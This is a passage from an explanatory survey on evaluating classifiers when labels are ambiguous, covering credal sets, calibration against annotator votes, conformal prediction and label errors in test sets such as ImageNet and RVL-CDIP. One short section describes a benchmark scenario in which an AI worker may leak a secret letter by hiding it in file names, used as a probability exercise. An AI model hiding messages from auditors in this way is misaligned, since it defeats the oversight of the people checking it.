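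The rule can be very cautious. If nine neighbours are labelled "cat" and one is labelled "dog", the belief in cat is 0.499 and the plausibility of dog is 0.501, because the method assigns conflicting evidence to the set of all classes. The rule therefore makes no prediction, and the result would be the same with a thousand neighbours labelled "cat" and one labelled "dog".

Fuchs and colleagues compared the method, a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses belief functions, with nine others on ordinary datasets with added wrong candidate labels and on four datasets with real partial labels. On average, it declined to classify about half of the test examples and was right on 95.5% of the rest. When they adjusted the other methods to decline as many, PRODEN, a neural network trained on gradually updated soft labels, was right on 94.0%, and an older nearest-neighbour method that counts votes was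 right on 91.2%. This suggests that belief functions improve a nearest-neighbour classifier considerably, but that a neural network with soft labels can come close.

The best method depends on the penalty for declining to answer. Fuchs and colleagues scored each method by adding its error rate on accepted predictions to the share it declined times a chosen penalty, so lower scores are better. With no penalty, which favours methods that decline often, the belief-function method scored 0.05 and PRODEN 0.12. PRODEN and the other competing methods used fixed thresholds, and PRODEN's scores imply that it declined only about 20% of examples. At a penalty of 0.2, the belief-function method scored 0.15 and PRODEN 0.16, which were not significantly different, and at higher penalties the competing methods are preferable. When the classifier had to answer every time, PRODEN was right on 64.2% of the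 examples with real partial labels and the belief-function method on 52.0%.

*Robust Partial-Label Learning by Leveraging Class Activation Values* (Fuchs and Kalinke, 2025) replaces the neighbours with a neural network that outputs evidence for each class. With three classes, the network might assign half of its belief to "cat" and leave the other half uncommitted. Sharing the uncommitted half equally gives cat a probability of 2/3, and the model also reports an uncertainty of 1/2. In the paper's experiments, the method performed better than its competitors with many wrong candidate labels, unfamiliar inputs and inputs altered to mislead the classifier. But it outputs a Dirichlet distribution instead of a set, and it is trained with the kind of penalty that makes an evidential network's uncertainty depend on a chosen setting.

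### What a set costs the user

Acting on a set of distributions requires a decision rule, and for the two-headed classifier the choice of rule can cancel out the set's benefit. The photo service pays 2 units to have an image checked and loses 10 if it files one wrongly. Suppose 70% of annotators label an image "cat", and the classifier's two heads give that class probabilities of 0.7 and 1.

| Basis for the decision | Probability of "cat" | Action | Expected cost if 70% of such images are cats | Expected cost if all are cats |
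|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label | 0.70 | Check | 2 | 2 |
| Worst case in the set | 0.70 | Check | 2 | 2 |
| Midpoint of the set | 0.85 | File as "cat" | 3 | 0 |

The worst-case rule leads to the same action as the soft label because the set's lower limit is the vote share. The midpoint saves money if the minority votes were mistakes, but costs more if they reflect real uncertainty about the animal. The service cannot determine which is true from the set alone.

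Users also have to choose how to measure a set's width. When Wang and Chau used the range of entropies within the set instead of its length, the selective score in one CIFAR-100 experiment fell from 90.9% to 83.7%.

The two-headed classifier needs little extra computation because it adds only one output layer, but it is not a full substitute for an ensemble. After training on CIFAR-10H, it had an 84% chance of giving a photograph of a house number a higher uncertainty than a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 98% for the ensemble. Combining five two-headed classifiers raised the figure to almost 100% but required five training runs. Belief functions restrict the choice of model more, because few models can output them, as Hoarau and colleagues acknowledge.

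### A comparison that would settle the matter

CIFAR-10H has enough votes to compare sets with single distributions directly. Researchers could train on some of its images, using 2, 5 or 10 randomly chosen votes for each, and keep all the votes on the other images for testing. They would train the same type of network separately on soft labels, soft labels with their vote counts, and credal labels whose margin depends on the number of votes. An ensemble trained on the soft labels would show what several training runs add. For every method, they would adjust the probabilities and decision threshold on the same separate set of images.

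The researchers would then use each method to decide whether to answer or pay for a check, at a range of costs, and add up the total cost of its decisions. They would also measure how wide each predicted set is and how far the human vote shares lie from it. Conformal prediction, which returns sets of possible labels, could be another baseline.

If sets of distributions help because they preserve the uncertainty that remains when there are few votes, their advantage should be largest with two votes per image and shrink as votes are added. If soft labels with vote counts lead to equally good decisions at every number of votes, the benefit comes from recording the amount of evidence and does not require sets.

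The researchers should then repeat the test with annotators who follow a different guideline, and add sets that include each guideline's label distribution. They could use the total cost to judge whether the wider sets are worth the extra checks.

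## What confidence should be checked against when test labels are ambiguous

Test labels usually come from the same source as the training labels, because dataset makers tend to label one large collection and set part of it aside for testing. A model that has learned the source's mistakes will therefore match the test labels too, and its confidence will look justified.

RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents sorted by type, is an extreme case. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) estimates that about 10.5% of its labels are wrong, yet models have reached 98.8% accuracy on it. If the test set has the same error rate, a model with that score disagrees with only 1.2% of the labels, so it must reproduce most of the wrong ones. Its true accuracy is at most 89.5% + 1.2% = 90.7%. If its average confidence is also 98.8%, it may look perfectly calibrated on the test labels while being at least 8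 points too confident about the documents. Memorization probably explains some of the agreement with wrong labels, since about 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training set.

### Scoring a 60–40 split

Correcting mistakes doesn't help when annotators reasonably disagree. Suppose annotators split 60–40 on each of 100 sentence pairs, and the dataset stores only the majority answer. The table compares two models, one that gives the majority answer a probability of 0.6 on every pair and one that gives it 0.99.

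| Probability of the majority answer | Calibration error, majority labels | Calibration error, one random annotator per pair | Cross-entropy against the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.673 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 1.848 |

The first model matches the annotators exactly, but the majority labels make it look badly underconfident, because its leading answer is "correct" every time.

Checking confidence against majority labels can make a model look better calibrated than a perfect forecast of the human votes. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed this on about 1,500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, which has 100 votes per pair. Measured against the majority labels, a hypothetical classifier that reproduces the vote shares had an expected calibration error of 0.25, while the language model RoBERTa had an error of 0.14.

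Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's prediction with the annotators' votes on each item, using three measures. The first is the entropy of the prediction minus the entropy of the votes. The second is the share of items on which the model ranks the classes in the same order as the annotators. The third, *DistCE*, is the total variation distance between the prediction and the vote shares. If the votes are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the model predicts (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the entropies are equal, but the order is wrong and DistCE is 0.3.

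How useful a repair appears depends on the measure. *Temperature scaling* divides all of a model's raw scores by one number, chosen on held-out examples, to make its predictions more or less confident. It cut RoBERTa's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but cut the model's average DistCE only from 0.26 to 0.22. RoBERTa made fewer badly wrong predictions after scaling, but also fewer nearly perfect ones.

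DistCE needs many votes per item. On a 60–40 item, a perfect prediction of 0.6 is on average 0.17 away from the share of five random votes, and 0.04 away from the share of 100. With a single vote, an overconfident prediction scores better than the perfect one, because a prediction of 1 has an expected distance of 0.40 and a prediction of 0.6 has an expected distance of 0.48. Squared distance doesn't favour overconfidence in this way, because its expected value is lowest at 0.6 however many votes there are.

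Calibration for groups of items needs much less data. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* keeps the usual calibration error but compares confidence with randomly chosen annotators' answers. On CIFAR-10H, temperature scaling fitted to majority labels left an error of 4.3% by this standard. Fitting it to one random annotator's answer per image reduced the error to about 1.5%, which was as good as using all the votes. On ChaosNLI, the same change reduced the error of a larger RoBERTa model from 10.6% to 2.8%.

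Fitting to majority labels can make calibration against individual annotators' answers worse. In an artificial example from the same paper, annotators split 70–30 on one of three groups of points. Temperature scaling lowered the calibration error against majority labels from 3.3% to 1.1% but raised it against individual answers from 6.3% to 9.6%.

Baan and colleagues' argument is a good reason to stop using majority labels for disputed items, but not to stop measuring calibration, because one randomly chosen annotator's answer per item is enough to test whether a model's confidence is right on average. Testing whether it is right for a particular item requires many annotators' answers to that item.

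### When there is a fact to find

If a better test can settle the question, a model's confidence should be checked against that test instead of people's judgments. Suppose 60% of dermatologists would call a certain kind of skin lesion melanoma, but biopsies show that only 20% of such lesions are. A model that gives a 0.6 probability of melanoma is perfectly calibrated to the dermatologists but overstates the risk threefold.

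Such cases occur in practice. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examines skin images that neural networks and expert dermatologists consistently misclassified. The dermatologists' agreement with the reference labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance agreement), was 0.61 on ordinary images and 0.08 on these. Their agreement with one another, on a similar scale, fell only from 0.46 to 0.28, which suggests that they shared some of their mistakes.

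However, a better test is not always available or conclusive. Scans, surgical reports and tissue samples often conflict in endometriosis, a disease in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. *The problem with the ‘truth’* therefore suggests recording a likelihood instead of a yes or no. Biopsy results are also unrepresentative if doctors biopsy only suspicious lesions, because a model can be well calibrated on those and badly calibrated on the rest.

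### Accuracy when dermatologists disagree

When there is no conclusive test, researchers can at least measure how much a score depends on the way they combined the experts' opinions. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) did this for classifiers that choose among 419 skin conditions. Several dermatologists had examined each case and given a *differential diagnosis*, a ranked list of the conditions they considered possible.

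The usual way to combine these lists gives a condition a weight of 1 for each first place, 1/2 for each second place and so on, with ties sharing the weight, then rescales the totals to sum to one. In one case, combining six dermatologists' lists gives about 33% to hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, and 27% to melanoma. Standard evaluation keeps only the top condition, so it treats hemangioma as the correct answer and ignores the weight on melanoma.

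Stutz and colleagues instead treat the combined percentages as uncertain. One of their two models draws many plausible sets of percentages from a Dirichlet distribution centred on the original ones. A setting called *reliability*, which acts much like a number of imaginary votes, controls how far the draws stray from the original percentages. Melanoma overtakes hemangioma in about 40% of draws with a reliability of 10, and in about 22% with a reliability of 100. The other model, Plackett–Luce, treats each list as a series of draws without repeats from a shared distribution.

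They then score a classifier on every draw. In the same case, one classifier's three suggestions included hemangioma but not melanoma, and another's included both. Standard evaluation would mark both classifiers as correct. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the first classifier's suggestions included the leading condition in 70% of draws, and the second's did in all of them.

In at least a quarter of the cases in the dataset, the leading condition was clearly uncertain. A classifier's accuracy could differ by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable draws, and the standard method usually overestimated accuracy. When Stutz and colleagues required a classifier's top two or three conditions to match the experts' top two or three exactly, accuracy dropped sharply and the ranking of the four classifiers changed. A drop is expected because an exact match among 419 conditions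 is a strict test, but the new ranking could lead a hospital to choose a different classifier. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) also finds that the best-ranked model often changes when scores allow for uncertain labels.

The results depend on the reliability setting, and Stutz and colleagues report a range of settings because nobody knows the right one.

Even skilled experts and AI systems can have low accuracy on disputed cases. If experts are evenly split between two diagnoses, another expert will match the recorded diagnosis only half the time, the same as someone tossing a coin. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes this point about both experts and AI systems, and argues that high scores are possible only when the reference answers are fairly certain.

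### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. A credal set contains probability distributions instead of labels.

The method needs held-out examples, say 99. The user notes the probability that the classifier gave to each example's recorded label, sorts the 99 probabilities, and takes the tenth smallest as the threshold. For a new input, the set contains every label whose probability is at least the threshold. If the threshold is 0.08 and the classifier gives cat 0.70, dog 0.20, frog 0.06 and deer 0.04, the set is {cat, dog}.

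The guarantee assumes that the new example comes from the same source as the other 99. The probability the classifier assigns to its correct label is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The set misses the label only if that probability ranks among the ten lowest, which happens 10% of the time. This holds even for a poor classifier, though its sets will be larger.

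Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only for the kind of label it was calibrated on. Suppose it is calibrated on 99 held-out items for 90% coverage, annotators split 60–40 on every item, and the classifier correctly predicts 0.6 and 0.4. With majority labels, the classifier gives all 99 recorded labels a probability of 0.6, so the threshold for including an answer is 0.6 and every set contains only the majority answer. These sets always contain the majority label but include a random annotator's answer only 60% of the time. If the recorded labels are instead random annotators' answers, about 40 of the 99 have a probability of 0.4, so the threshold drops to 0.4 and every set contains both answers.

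Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) measured this gap on the same dermatology data in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*. They aimed for 73% coverage, to match the base classifier's top-three accuracy. Sets calibrated on the leading diagnosis contained, on average, only 62% of the probability that the dermatologists' combined opinions assigned to different conditions. They then drew ten labels for each held-out case from those combined opinions and calibrated on all of them. Coverage rose to 73%, and the average set grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. The larger sets are less convenient, but in one example the larger set included melanoma, which the smaller set had omitted.

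The usual coverage guarantee holds when one label is drawn per case, but the result depends on which labels are drawn. Drawing several labels per case makes the result more stable but weakens the guarantee, because ten labels for one patient are not ten separate examples. The proven limit on the miss rate is then twice the intended rate, so a 73% coverage target guarantees only 46%, although coverage in the experiments stayed close to 73%. Stutz and colleagues recover nearly the full guarantee by setting aside some of the held-out cases for a correction. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) recovers all of it by combining the evidence from the draws differently.

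The guarantee is an average over all cases, so it can hold even if the sets for ambiguous cases often omit a plausible diagnosis, as long as those for clear cases nearly always contain the answer. It is also about the experts' combined opinion, which may be wrong.

### Errors in standard test sets

Wrong labels are common even in the best-known test sets. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten of them, then showed flagged examples to five people each. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. The average error rate was at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for the handwritten digits in MNIST to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. The rate was 5.8% for ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use for testing.

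Many of these apparent errors were ambiguous. Of the 2,916 ImageNet labels that failed the check, reviewers agreed on a different single label for only 1,428. In the other cases, they thought both suggested labels applied, thought neither did, or could not agree.

Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 as a whole. On the mislabelled images, however, larger models matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if the share of mislabelled ImageNet images were 6 percentage points higher, ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

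Later audits of ImageNet found more ambiguity. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports that, in a new annotation of 625 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, about 40% of the images have several valid labels and about 5% have none. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) shows that such errors carry over into other test sets built from ImageNet.

Test sets made of difficult examples can have especially high rates of label error. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong, and a good model fails on 5% of the correctly labelled images and 90% of the mislabelled ones. Nearly half of its failures are then on mislabelled images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 40% of the labels in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that models find difficult, are wrong.

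*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flags questions on which stronger language models are marked wrong more often than weaker ones. Of the flagged questions, 81% had wrong or subjective reference answers, compared with 3% of the others. The method would probably miss errors that strong models have learned to reproduce, as on RVL-CDIP.

### Questions with known probabilities

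Researchers can avoid uncertain test labels by simulating the situations that the questions describe. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang et al., 2026) simulates paper reviews, company defaults and an audit of an AI system that may be leaking a secret. A fixed rule determines each outcome, but the model sees only a short memo that omits some relevant facts. Researchers can calculate the exact probability of each outcome given the memo by considering every situation that fits it and adding up the probabilities of those that lead to that outcome.

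In the audit, an AI worker has a secret letter. Half the time it writes this letter at a fixed position in a file name, and otherwise every letter in the name is random. Suppose we know from the memo that the secret is one of the letters from a to h, and the file name has an h at that position. An h had a 1/8 chance of appearing there if the worker leaked the secret and a 1/26 chance if it did not. The probability of a leak is therefore (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/26), or 76.5%.

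Dai and colleagues gave 16 models 25 solved examples each and measured how far the models' stated probabilities diverged from the exact ones. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on paper reviews, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best on the other two tasks. More examples did not always help. On paper reviews, GPT-5.6 Luna's average divergence rose from 0.20 with no examples to 0.41 with 50.

The benchmark also shows how misleading recorded outcomes can be. AI agents with access to the test answers could predict every recorded outcome correctly, which is impossible from the memos alone. Yet their decisions were still worse than the best possible ones when measured against the exact probabilities.

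A small calibration error is not always evidence of a fault. Dai and colleagues tested a measure that reports the largest calibration gap across about 50 overlapping groups of cases. Even the exact probabilities had an error above zero on this measure, because the outcomes in a finite sample never match them perfectly.

These tests are exact because Dai and colleagues know how every label arose. They measure how well a model estimates probabilities when outcomes are uncertain, but not how it handles annotators who follow different rules.

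### Matching the check to the view

Each of the four views of label ambiguity calls for a different check:

| View of ambiguity | What to check | Test labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Calibration against the true class | Answers verified by a better method |
| Missing knowledge | How often the predicted set contains the label distribution, and how wide the set is | Many votes per item |
| Something to measure with repeated labels | Second-order calibration | At least two independent labels per item |
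| Real disagreement | Distance from the vote shares, or accuracy in predicting each person's answers | Many votes per item, or labels with annotator names |

*Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024) applies conformal prediction to credal sets, using CIFAR-10H and the dermatology data. Dai and colleagues confirm that a model can match the results of a few labels per item and still be far from the true spread of probabilities.

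If annotators really disagree, the people who label the test set should resemble the people who will use the model. The photo site should therefore test on labels from the team whose rule will apply.

When labels are noisy, it is important to verify a random sample of test items, not only those where the model's prediction differs from the label. On RVL-CDIP, the predictions of a model with 98.8% accuracy differ from so few labels that reviewing those cases would uncover at most about one in nine of the wrong labels. A random sample of 400 pages would contain about 42 wrong labels, and the model's predictions would match roughly 37 of them.
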